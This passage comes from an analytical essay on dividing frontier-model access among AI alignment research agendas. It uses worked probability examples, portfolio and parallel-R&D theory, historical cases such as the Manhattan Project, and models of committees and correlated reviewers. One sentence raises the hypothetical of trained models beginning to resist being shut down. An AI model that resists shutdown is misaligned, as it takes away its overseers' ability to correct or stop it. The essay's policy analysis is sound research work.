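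Engler also reports Koopman's finding that replanning halfway gains nothing if the only news is that the search has not succeeded yet. The best division of the first six units gives 3.9 to A, 1.9 to B and 0.2 to C. If nothing works, A becomes less likely, and the three probabilities are then exactly one third each. The other six units should therefore be divided equally, which brings the totals to 5.9, 3.9 and 2.2. These match the original plan for all twelve units, which already allowed for A becoming less likely after early failure.

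### When nobody trusts the probabilities

The best split depends on the probabilities assigned to the agendas. If the true odds are reversed, with A at 0.2 and C at 0.5, the split that looked best succeeds with probability 0.554. The equal split still gives 0.632, and putting everything on A gives 0.190. An allocator who doesn't trust the odds at all might choose the split with the best worst case. The worst case is that the right agenda is the one with the least access, so by this standard the allocator should split access equally.

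Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, prove a related result for financial investments. Their investor has a prior about the losses on $N$ assets but takes seriously every probability distribution within a certain distance, $\kappa$, of that prior. The investor then chooses the portfolio with the least risk under the worst of these distributions. For portfolio weights $w$, the worst-case risk is

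$$\text{risk under the prior} + C\kappa\lVert w\rVert,$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on how the investor measures risk, and $\lVert w\rVert$ measures the size of the weights and is smallest when they are all equal. As $\kappa$ grows, so does the weight of the second term, and the best portfolio approaches an equal split. Pflug and colleagues tried this with 151 weekly returns on seven assets, including shares, bonds and gold. The portfolios came close to equal quickly, and under one measure of risk they became exactly equal.

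The result is a weaker guide to research access than its title suggests. Pflug and colleagues explicitly do not recommend the equal split in general, and their proof does not extend to the Kullback-Leibler distance, another common measure of how far apart two distributions are. Other treatments of ambiguity can lead to less diversification. Lotfi and Zenios (2022), in *Portfolio selection under ambiguity and the under-diversification puzzle*, use ambiguity to explain why investors hold so much of their own country's shares. Even in finance, investors are rarely completely ignorant. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, note that people can often estimate the behaviour of individual assets accurately.

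*Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, an essay that applies the result to charitable donations, adds the condition that the ambiguity be high and similar for every option. It treats doing nothing as one more option, with its own equal share. The split therefore depends on how the options are listed. If somebody relabels one of three options as two agendas, its supporters get half the access instead of a third, without any new evidence. An allocator who follows the rule still needs a view about which agendas are really different.

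An allocator can also reach a nearly equal split without a worst-case rule. One who found the original odds and the reversed odds equally credible could average them to get 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, and the best split would then be 4.2, 3.6 and 4.2 units. Deep uncertainty about which agenda is ahead therefore makes a fairly even split reasonable both for cautious allocators and for those who maximise the chance of success.

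### Spreading access in order to learn

Early work on several agendas can also show where the rest of the access should go. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, studied this for US Air Force research. His *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommended parallel projects most clearly when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

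*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out and criticises a worked example from Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs 10 million dollars and takes 20 months, and nobody knows whether the design is good until it is finished. If the design is good, which has a probability of 0.4, completing the aircraft takes another 50 million dollars and 20 months. Otherwise it takes another 100 million dollars and 50 months.

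With one prototype, the project is expected to cost 90 million dollars and take 58 months. With two at once, it is expected to cost 88 million dollars and take 50.8 months. The second prototype saves more than it costs because it cuts the chance of having only a bad design from 60% to 36%. A third raises the expected cost to about 91 million dollars but saves another four months. Nelson found that three were best if each month of delay cost the Air Force a million dollars.

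Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs in sequence. The Air Force could build one prototype and start another only if the first disappointed. With up to three attempts, the expected cost falls to 80.4 million dollars, less than any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Scherer finds that parallel work is most worthwhile when success is very valuable. If an alignment method is useful only when it arrives before AI systems reach some level of capability, an allocator does not have time to test agendas one after another. Scherer also finds a large gain from holding some trials back for a second round, but little further gain from adding more rounds.

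The wartime atomic bomb programme is a famous example of parallel research. US authorities began with five methods of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about 100 million dollars, and carried four into production. Scherer notes that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuge separation was among the favourites in December 1941, but the engineers could not make it work, and the authorities cancelled the plant in November 1942. The programme is evidence for spreading research over several approaches, but because one government ran all five efforts, it is little evidence on whether several bodies should choose the approaches.

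The running example illustrates how much early learning could be worth. Suppose one unit spent on each agenda reveals which is right. The allocator then gives that agenda the remaining nine units, for a total of ten, which raises the chance of success to 0.918. Alignment research will rarely give such a clear signal. The disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders, for instance, were a poor guide to the prospects of interpretability. Early tests also take considerable resources when they need deep access. But even a noisy signal has some value, and an allocator who backs only A can learn about B and C only by elimination.

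Dung and Mai suggest that agendas not currently in the lead could also supply backup methods. Developers could switch to one if conditions changed, for instance if models trained in the usual way began to resist being shut down.

### When it is better to back one agenda

All these gains, except those from learning, rely on diminishing returns. If the right agenda instead succeeded with probability $x/12$, every unit would add the same amount. Moving a unit from A to B would then always lower the chance of success, because A is more likely to be right. A risk-neutral allocator, who cares only about the average result, should put everything on A, even if the probability of being right were 0.34 for A and 0.33 for B.

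Returns may even increase at first. Researchers who are alone in a field have few tools to borrow and few colleagues to catch their mistakes, and a half-developed safety method may protect nobody. Kitcher thought this pattern might be the more realistic one. His alternative curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when the method has as many people as it can use. If an agenda needs $M$ units to mature, the right agenda succeeds with probability

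$$s(x) = 3\left(\frac{x}{M}\right)^2 - 2\left(\frac{x}{M}\right)^3$$

for $x$ up to $M$, and with certainty beyond that. The table shows the chance of success in the running example under each assumption.

| Returns to access | All 12 units on A | 6, 4 and 2 units | 4 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (original curve) | 0.475 | 0.657 | 0.632 |
| Constant | 0.500 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| Slow start, 12 units to mature | 0.500 | 0.343 | 0.259 |
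| Slow start, 4 units to mature | 0.500 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

If an agenda needs all 12 units to mature, the equal split roughly halves the chance of success. If it needs only four, backing A alone wastes eight units. A slow start therefore favors concentration only when the available access is small compared with what one agenda needs. Between these cases, the allocator should usually back fewer agendas, but not necessarily just one. If each agenda needs six units, giving six to A and six to B yields a 0.80 chance of success, compared with 0.74 for the equal split.

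Learning can also justify spreading access even when returns are constant. If one unit on each agenda is enough to identify the right one, the remaining units can go to that agenda, which then has ten of the 12 units and succeeds with probability 0.83, compared with 0.5 for backing A from the start. The case for concentration therefore assumes both that returns don't diminish over the range of access available and that small trials reveal little.

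Nobody appears to have measured these curves for any alignment agenda, but they probably differ between agendas, as they do between kinds of search. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961), de Guenin considered the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but found definite drawbacks elsewhere. In representation engineering, researchers find and edit the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai describe it as an addition to an existing model that needs few extra resources, so a small team could probably learn a lot from a little access. Scientist AI, by contrast, would eventually need a new system trained from scratch, and a small share of the resources might achieve almost nothing.

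Some evidence, such as METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic, suggests that deep access produces useful results early. The second test of sparse autoencoders in 2025 mostly confirmed the first, as we would expect if returns diminish. But these studies addressed narrow questions, and finding a flaw is easier than building a method that works. It seems reasonable to assume diminishing returns for agendas that study or modify existing models, and slow early progress for those that must build something new.

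Researchers are not interchangeable either. Moving a unit from A to C helps only if a competent team wants to work on C, and a specialist in interpretability may contribute little to work on debate. The twelve units in the example could go to any agenda, but a real allocator has to choose among the teams that apply.

Researchers left to choose for themselves may also fail to spread out across projects. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, criticise Kitcher's approach for assuming that scientists know the return curves and what everybody else is working on. They simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easier project and a harder one of equal value. As the scientists saw fewer of their colleagues' choices, more of them picked the easier project, until nobody worked on the harder one. With several brokers, too, somebody has to know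 where the existing effort has gone.

### Agendas that fail for the same reason

The running example favors spreading access in one respect. It assumes that exactly one agenda is right, so B or C must work whenever A is wrong, whereas real agendas can all be wrong.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a common problem, such as models learning early in training to hide their intentions, makes all three agendas fail. Every probability in the original example then halves. Backing A alone gives a probability of 0.238 and the best split gives 0.329, so the gain from spreading falls from 0.182 to 0.091. The best split stays the same, because the common problem affects every agenda equally. But the drawbacks of spreading access do not halve, so they could outweigh the gain if a common problem is likely enough.

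The gain from spreading access disappears if all three agendas rest on one assumption. If that assumption holds with probability 0.5, and work on any of the agendas can succeed when it holds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.475 however the allocator divides the 12 units.

Partial overlap changes each agenda's share. If A and B work under the same conditions, which hold with probability 0.8, and C works only when A and B fail, the allocator should treat A and B as one agenda. Its best plan gives them 8.8 units between them and C the other 3.2. C got only 2.2 units when A and B were real alternatives, although it was just as likely to be right.

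Dung and Mai's comparison indicates where such overlap is likely. They judged that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation (using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model) share almost all their ways of failing, because all three are additions to the same basic training process. Giving one team access for each would hardly be diversification. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only weakness both clearly have is that a model may carry its alignment training over to new situations in dangerous ways, and in Dung and Mai's analysis all seven techniques except Scientist AI share it. An allocator would need judgements like these, even tentative ones, to tell whether the agendas in its portfolio fail in different ways.

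Scherer adds a reason why overlap between trials may depend on who chooses them. His simulations assume that trials are independent, but he warns that this may be false when one organisation runs many trials and favours certain broad technical approaches. More of its trials would then hit the same target, lowering the average payoff for a given number of trials.

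## Whether a single broker could spread access itself

A single broker could get the same gains from spreading access over several agendas as several brokers could. If three brokers with four units apiece end up giving four units to each of A, B and C, a single broker with all 12 could choose the same division. This is the replication objection to premise 3, the claim that a single allocator will not spread access well. A single broker could choose any split that several brokers can reach, so the best possible single broker does at least as well as any group. In the running example, the best split succeeds with probability 0.657, and adding brokers cannot raise that figure.

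Premise 3 therefore has to be a claim about how real brokers behave. Its defenders need to show that a single broker with realistic beliefs, information and pressures is likely to fall well short of the best split, and that several brokers would come closer to it.

### Single authorities that diversified

In the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, a single authority backed several methods at once. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that in May 1942 Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, asked for recommendations on every approach to the bomb, whatever the cost. The scientists who met in response considered four ways of producing fissile material and recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. That December, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, President Roosevelt approved full-scale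 plants for three: gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium.

The commitment to several methods was less secure than this outline suggests. By November 1942 Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley had pushed the electromagnetic method into the lead. Atomic Archive's *Isotope Separation Methods* reports that the programme's executive committee toyed with backing only Lawrence's method until its chairman, James Conant, dissuaded the others. The same authority that kept several methods going could have dropped all but one with a single decision.

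Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, deliberately backed a range of candidates to guard against problems with safety, effectiveness, manufacturing or timing. Gustave Perna, the general who ran its operations, told a Senate committee that the plan was to back two candidates on each of four platforms (Perna 2021, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*). A platform is a general way of making vaccines, such as using messenger RNA to carry the genetic code for a viral protein into the body's cells.

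According to the Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the government ended up backing six candidates on three platforms and none on the fourth. Two of those three platforms, including messenger RNA, had never produced a licensed vaccine. If the government had backed only proven platforms, it would have missed both of the vaccines that regulators authorised in December 2020, which used messenger RNA and each had about 95% efficacy.

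Warp Speed had advantages that an access broker would lack, though. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines, so it could support six candidates without underfunding any of them. Large trials with common measures of success then showed clearly within months which vaccines worked. The candidates were also already visible, because the selection criteria required early data and a credible path to more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Those criteria suited an emergency with a known goal, but they would suit alignment research much less well, since a good idea may take years to produce impressive data and the field has no equivalent of the final trial.

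Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, diversified its giving under uncertainty that no trial could resolve. Its staff had to compare causes such as global health, farm animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. The comparison depended on what they called worldviews, which are sets of highly debatable beliefs on questions such as how much a chicken's suffering matters. They put substantial money behind every worldview they found highly plausible, although they aimed to be risk-neutral.

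The staff's main argument relies on diminishing returns, as the running example does. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good to fund as each of the others, and that ten times as much money does only twice as much good. If each of the other nine yields one unit of good from an equal share of the money, spreading the money evenly yields 14 units, while giving it all to the best one yields ten. The staff acknowledged that this argument fails if the opportunities under one worldview are orders of magnitude better than the rest.

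Open Philanthropy also argued from fairness. If people with different values had to agree on how to use resources before they knew who would hold them, they would probably agree that whoever ended up with far more than the others should fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On the figures above, the holder would lose at most half of what they could otherwise achieve, and everyone else would gain a great deal. Supporters of rival alignment agendas could reasonably make the same agreement before anyone appointed a broker, and a single broker could then honour it.

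The staff still decided which worldviews were plausible enough to fund. They also conceded that their bets shared some reasoning and approaches, which limited how much they could learn from their own record. People retell cases like these because the diversification was deliberate and, in the bomb and vaccine programmes, successful. Few people write the history of a funder that backed one approach and never found out what it had missed. The cases are therefore good evidence that a single broker can diversify, but a poor guide to how often one would.

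### A broker that is too sure

A broker's split is only as good as its beliefs about the odds. Suppose the true odds in the running example are still 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, but a single broker believes they are 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. Using the same method as before, it sets $0.9\,e^{-x_A/4}$ equal to $0.07\,e^{-x_B/4}$ and gives C nothing, because even the first unit on C seems to add too little. A gets about 11.1 units and B about 0.9. The broker expects to succeed with probability 0.86, but the true probability is 0.529.

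Suppose three brokers hold four units each, and each is just as overconfident, but about a different agenda. A broker this sure of its favourite would give units to its second choice only if it had more than ten, so each puts all four on its favourite. Together they produce the equal split, which succeeds with probability 0.632.

| Who decides | Units on A, B and C | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
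| One broker that believes 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the true odds) | 5.9, 3.9, 2.2 | 0.657 |
| One broker that believes 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 8.3, 3.3, 0.5 | 0.626 |
| One broker that believes 0.9, 0.07, 0.03 | 11.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.529 |
| Three brokers, each 0.9 sure of a different agenda | 4, 4, 4 | 0.632 |

A single broker whose beliefs match the true odds does best. Moderate overconfidence does little harm, since a broker that gives A a probability of 0.7 does nearly as well as the three. Several brokers are clearly better only when the single broker is badly wrong. These figures favour the single broker, because its first choice is the most likely agenda. If it were instead 0.9 sure of C, with A as its second choice, its chance of success would be 0.288.

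Someone deciding between one broker and three does not know in advance which sort of single broker they will get. If it will be either well calibrated or 0.9 sure of A, the single broker is the better choice only if the probability that it is well calibrated is above about 80%. This comparison leaves out the disadvantages of having three brokers and assumes that the three favour different agendas.

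Defenders of the replication objection can reasonably reply that a single broker could adopt a rule that no agenda may have more than half of the access. The overconfident broker that assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 could then give A only six units, and would divide the rest into about 4.7 for B and 1.3 for C. The chance of success would rise to 0.651, which is higher than the three overconfident brokers achieve without a cap.

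The broker would not want the cap, because by its own beliefs the cap lowers the chance of success from 0.86 to 0.76. It would therefore see a strong case for an exception every time it reviewed its portfolio. The executive committee of 1942 was in a similar position when the electromagnetic method pulled ahead. A cap probably works only if somebody other than the broker can enforce it.

A broker could also correct its own confidence. Open Philanthropy's staff doubted their best guess partly because intelligent, reasonable people knew the arguments for each worldview and still rejected it. An access broker that noticed the disagreements over interpretability or feedback training could likewise assign more even odds to the competing views, and would then need no rule. But the most overconfident brokers are the least likely to make this correction.

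A well-calibrated broker may not stay that way. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, studied how the quality of managers changes over time when existing managers appoint new ones, and found that quality varies more in a centralised system. A highly capable person at the top of such a system greatly improves appointments throughout it, and an incapable one presumably makes them much worse.

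The early history of the bomb programme fits this result. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* describes the first body responsible for it, an advisory committee under the physicist Lyman Briggs. Early in 1940 Briggs allocated $6,000 to the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues for chain-reaction research, and that spring the committee would proceed only on a small scale, a step or two at a time. Two years later, under Bush, the same government was building in parallel regardless of cost. Anyone judging single authorities by the Manhattan Project of 1942 should also consider the committee of 1940.

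### Agendas the broker never considers

Caps and equal splits both need a list of agendas, and a broker can divide access only among those on its list. In the running example, a broker that knows the odds but has never heard of C divides the 12 units between A and B and succeeds with probability 0.627. That is only 0.030 below the best split, because C was the least likely agenda. If the missing agenda is A instead, the probability falls to 0.391. A broker cannot easily tell whether it has overlooked a strong agenda or a weak one.

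In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) presume that it is difficult, or more accurately impossible, for people to share all their information completely. If so, one broker cannot simply acquire everything that several would know. The single broker in the replication objection can then order the division that several brokers would have reached only if it somehow knows what that division is.

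One Manhattan Project method survived because a second body paid for it. Around 1940 Philip Abelson, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution, was studying liquid thermal diffusion, which separates the two forms of uranium by heating one wall of a tall column and cooling the other. According to Atomic Archive's *Liquid Thermal Diffusion*, the Uranium Committee took a brief interest but concluded that the process was not worth pursuing. The Navy, however, wanted nuclear-powered submarines. According to the Nuclear Museum, it gave Abelson $100,000, and he began work on a pilot plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard.

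Roosevelt had meanwhile made the bomb an Army programme and excluded the Navy from its deliberations. According to the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, the Army's two main uranium plants, one electromagnetic and one using gaseous diffusion, ran into serious trouble in 1944. In late April, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory designing the bomb, wrote to General Leslie Groves, the project's director, about Abelson's results. Groves had not kept up with the Navy's research. He authorised a thermal diffusion plant, which builders completed in 69 days.

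This is close to what the diversification argument predicts. One allocator rejected an approach, another supported it from its own budget and for its own reasons, and the approach was ready when the favoured methods ran into trouble. A central planner streamlining the programme in 1942 would have had good reason to stop the Navy's work as a distraction. But the case also shows a drawback of separate allocators. Because the two services barely communicated, the Army learned of thermal diffusion only after its own plants were in difficulty, and it might have used the method earlier if one body had overseen everything. This is also a single case, and Abelson's results helped only because somebody noticed them.

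A determined broker could spread access somewhat as several brokers would, by paying scouts to look for unfamiliar agendas or by reserving some access for proposals its own staff dislike. How well that would work depends on who judges the proposals the scouts bring back.

### Committees and the proposals that nobody objects to

A single broker would probably use a committee, and committees have a systematic effect on unusual proposals. Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares two ways of organising decisions. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each level approves it in turn. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve projects on their own, so a project that one of them rejects can still go ahead. Their 1988 paper extends the comparison to committees and organisations of any size.

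Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers make two kinds of mistake, rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. If each of $n$ reviewers approves a certain kind of project with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the organisation requires at least $k$ approvals, the project gets through with probability

$$h = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $j$ reviewers approve. Suppose a reviewer accepts a good but unconventional project with probability 0.3 and a bad project with probability 0.1. The table gives the results under three rules.

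| Rule | Good unconventional projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three reviewers | 66% | 27% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 22% | 3% |

A majority vote makes the committee more cautious than any of its members. Even if every member is open-minded enough to back nearly a third of the good unconventional projects, the committee will still turn down almost four in five. A member who favors such a project needs a second member to agree, so the projects that get through tend to be ones that nobody much objects to.

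Caution is useful because a looser rule also admits more bad projects. If 100 unconventional proposals include 20 good ones, the majority rule accepts about four good and two bad, while the any-one-of-three rule accepts about 13 good and 22 bad. The looser rule is better only if the gain from a good project is more than about 2.2 times the loss from a bad one. Alignment research may well pass that test, since one working method could make up for a great many failures. But this calculation assumes no limit on how many projects can go ahead. If there is room for only ten teams, someone must still choose among the 35 accepted proposals, and every bad project chosen takes a place from another.

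Reading proposals also costs money, and Sah and Stiglitz treat this cost as central. They point out that if reading were free, an organisation could consult enough people to select projects without error. A single reviewer costs the least, because they read each proposal only once. A committee of three reads every proposal three times. In a polyarchy, a proposal goes to the next reviewer only if the previous one rejects it, so in this example a good project gets about 2.2 readings on average and a bad one about 2.7.

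A single broker could use the acceptance rule behind these figures by employing three programme officers and letting each approve projects alone. Sah and Stiglitz themselves observe that a polyarchy has the same acceptance rule as a committee that requires only one vote, although people use the figures to argue for several brokers. The replication objection therefore applies here too, and a defender of premise 3 has to explain why the broker would not do this. One plausible reason is that the broker answers for every failure under its own name. After several of one officer's odd choices fail, a director will be tempted to require a second officer's signature, which turns the any-one-of-three rule back into a majority.

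The results also hold only if reviewers err independently. Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj report in *Silicon Reviewers* that a quarter of funding decisions would reverse with different reviewers. When reviewers disagree because of noise, having several of them gives an unusual proposal more chances. Having three officers helps much less if they all reject a proposal for the same reason, and officers hired by the same director may well share their reasons.

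### A simulated funder with a limited view

Reviewers can also miss good projects without being timid or biased. *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, by the philosopher Shahar Avin, describes a computer simulation of a field of science that depends on a central funder. The field is a square grid on which every point is a possible project. Neighbouring points are similar projects, and the height of a point represents how significant the project's result would be. The computer places hills of various sizes on the grid at random.

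Each simulated scientist works at one point on a grant of two to seven years. When the grant ends, the height of that point goes into the field's running total, and the scientist applies to move to the highest neighbouring point. Newcomers apply to work at random points. The funder then chooses from the whole pool, and about one applicant in five succeeds. Avin compared several rules for choosing:

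- Perfect foresight: the funder picks the projects that really are the most significant. No funder could do this, so it serves as a benchmark.
- Peer review: the funder picks the most significant projects among those close enough to past work for anyone to judge them, which normally means within two steps on the grid.
- Lottery: the funder picks at random.
- Renewal: the funder keeps supporting the original scientists and admits nobody new.

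The landscape changes as the scientists work. Repeating a finished project has no value. A major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill elsewhere. Avin ran each rule five times over 50 simulated years, on grids of several sizes.

On grids of 100 by 100 points or more, the lottery accumulated much more significance than peer review. When all the changes to the landscape were switched on, the lottery did about as well as perfect foresight. Avin then tried a mixture he called triage, which also did well. It awarded half of the grants by peer review to familiar projects and half by lottery to projects too unfamiliar to judge. Peer review improved when the funder could see further, but triage kept an advantage even when the funder could judge projects four or five steps away from past work.

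The simulated reviewers are better than real ones because they pool everything the field has learned and rank the projects they can see without error or favouritism. They fall behind only because they will not fund projects they cannot see, so they keep returning to areas of research that earlier work has exhausted. This supports the worry behind premise 3 that an honest, expert allocator could still keep a field too close to what it already knows.

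But Avin's simulation has only one funder, and changing how that funder chooses solves the problem. The simulation therefore cannot show that several funders would do better. If anything, the result supports the replication objection, since a single broker could reserve half of its access for a lottery among competent proposals that it cannot assess.

In the simulation, newcomers turn up at random points, so the lottery always has mavericks to fund. A real lottery might not. Avin acknowledges that scientists' training and contacts make this assumption unrealistic, and warns against basing policy directly on one idealised model. Real applicants also anticipate what their judges will favour. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) treats scientists as people who shape their research to gain prestige, money and a continuing career, so peer review steers them towards some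 questions and away from others before anyone has rejected anything. With one access broker, every researcher who needs a frontier model would learn to suit the same tastes, and a lottery would draw from a pool that the broker had already narrowed without meaning to. Several brokers with different tastes would give an unusual researcher somewhere else to apply, which a rule inside one broker can't easily do.

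### Central direction and a single patron

The older argument against a single decider is that nobody at the centre can know enough. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, imagines a group of helpers who want to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each works alone on a separate heap of pieces, they will fit hardly any together. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each new piece shows the others what has become possible. Under a single authority, the group could do no more than the person at the centre could do alone. Polanyi thought the same was true of scientists, and that directing them centrally would bring progress "virtually to a standstill".

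Polanyi had watched a milder attempt in 1945, when the University Grants Committee, which distributed public money to British universities, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. He helped to draw up the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. The universities seem to have ignored the recommendations, and nobody told Polanyi, a professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, about the one that concerned his field. He concluded that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the spontaneous growth of science. A few lists that came with no money are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but the episode does suggest that even a distinguished body may find it hard to identify the subjects everybody is neglecting.

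But Polanyi's argument is against directing scientists, and a broker could let teams propose their own projects and decide only which ones get access. His jigsaw analogy also assumes that the helpers can see each other's pieces. When a developer restricts what visiting researchers may publish, as OpenAI does for results on internal-only models, they lose much of the benefit of independent work, however many brokers there are.

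Dependence on one patron is a more practical danger. Polanyi recalls that the Soviet authorities were able to stop research in genetics for 25 years because no independent patron within the country could keep it going. The British universities were better protected. In a 1946 memorandum, their vice-chancellors invited more government guidance in the national interest, but it had little effect. In Polanyi's view, this was because separate, competing universities still made the most important decisions, such as whom to appoint.

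A single access broker would depend on funders for money and on developers for models. A funder who disliked a research agenda, or a developer that expected it to produce embarrassing results, would have only one organisation to persuade. The broker might not even notice that it was giving way, since there is always a respectable reason to prefer a less awkward proposal. Several brokers with separate funding would be harder to sway together. But the developer of a particular model could still cut off every broker at once, unless it had committed to shares of access that it could not withdraw.

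Polanyi argued that it makes no difference whether research money comes from a few sources or many, so long as each grant follows the scientific community's judgement of the most promising people and subjects. He accepted that this judgement is sometimes wrong and that original work may suffer for it, but thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks. On his account, three brokers who all deferred to the same leading researchers would distribute access much as one broker would.

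## When several brokers are really independent

Premise 4 is that several independent brokers will spread access better than one. It fails if the brokers are formally separate but make the same judgements.

### What independence means

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish causal dependence, where one person's opinion influences another's, from probabilistic dependence, where opinions are correlated. Opinions can be correlated without influencing one another if they have a common cause. If sunny weather makes every juror a little more lenient, jurors who never speak to one another will still tend to acquit on the same days.

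Two brokers judge independently if, for an agenda that deserves access, learning that one rejected it makes it no more likely that the other did. If one rejection does make the other more likely, their errors are correlated, and having both brokers gives less protection than it appears to. Agreement alone doesn't show dependence, since competent brokers will often agree on a good agenda because it is good.

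Separate judgements can also exist within one organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants that three panels recommended to a single donor, Jaan Tallinn. The six-member Main panel recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while the three-member Freedom panel recommended $1.56 million. For SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, the Main panel recommended $1.42 million and the Freedom panel $77,000. Across all 88 grants, the Main and Freedom panels' amounts are almost uncorrelated (about 0.03).

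However, the panels could not make awards themselves. Tallinn chose how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a grant-making platform, reports that in 2026 the company that runs the fund's process did not carry out some of its evaluators' recommendations. Brokers that are legally separate can act on their own judgements, but those judgements may still be alike.

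### How many brokers a group amounts to

Suppose $n$ judges each estimate an agenda's prospects. Their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

Independent judges would have an average with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The group is therefore only as accurate as a smaller number of independent judges, which is its effective number:

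$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Four brokers with $r = 0.6$ count as $4/2.8$, or about 1.4, independent brokers. As $n$ grows, this effective number approaches $1/r$, so it stays below 1.67. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same kind of result for information sources in general and found the upper limits remarkably low.

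| Average correlation | 3 brokers | 4 brokers | 10 brokers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Four brokers with a correlation of 0.2 provide as much diversification as an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.4. Beyond the first few brokers, making them more different therefore usually helps more than adding another.

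Nobody has measured $r$ for access brokers, but researchers have measured it for AI models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each pair. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The experiment tested models rather than people, but it shows that evaluators from competing companies can share many of the same errors.

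The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated. Kohli got nearly the same answer with a method that does not need this assumption, but brokers might form clusters that do not show up in an average. They might also disagree about ordinary proposals and still fail together on unusual ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes AI judges that fail together generally from those that fail together on a vulnerable subgroup of cases.

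The formula also describes judges who average their views, whereas brokers award access separately, so the danger is that they all reject the same good project. If three reviewers each have an independent 0.3 probability of approving a good but unconventional project, the chance that at least one approves it is 66%. If the three instead share a single verdict on 60% of projects and judge the rest independently, which gives a correlation of 0.6, the chance falls to 44%, compared with 30% for one reviewer.

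### Three brokers that all favour A

In the running example, three overconfident brokers produced the equal split and succeeded with probability 0.632 because each favoured a different agenda. Now suppose all three are 0.9 sure of A, and each awards its four units without considering the others' awards. With only four units each, none would give any to B, so all 12 go to A and the chance of success is 0.475. A single broker with the same beliefs would do better, at 0.529, because it would see that A had enough and give its last unit or so to B.

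The three could match the single broker by announcing their awards as they made them. Without announcements, even brokers who know the true odds do worse than a single broker would. Each would give about three units to A, one to B and none to C. Their total success probability would be 0.604, compared with 0.657 for one broker with the same beliefs and all 12 units.

Independence would not guarantee the equal split either. Suppose each broker is still overconfident, but its favourite is A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, independently of the others. The three brokers favour three different agendas only 18% of the time, and the same one 16% of the time. Their average chance of success is 0.547. A single overconfident broker averages 0.436 if its favourite is drawn with the same probabilities and its second choice is the more likely of the other two agendas.

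Independence therefore helps, but the equal split needs brokers that differ more than they would by chance. According to earlier work on voting summarised in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), negative dependence can improve a group's decisions because one member's error is more likely to coincide with another's correct choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls negative correlation a rare but interesting possibility. Anyone setting up several brokers would probably have to choose ones that tend to disagree.

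### Who funds AI safety research

A shared donor can make separate brokers act like a single broker. New access brokers would probably seek money from the people who already fund AI safety research. This table uses Manifund's figures, some of them estimates, for 13 funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
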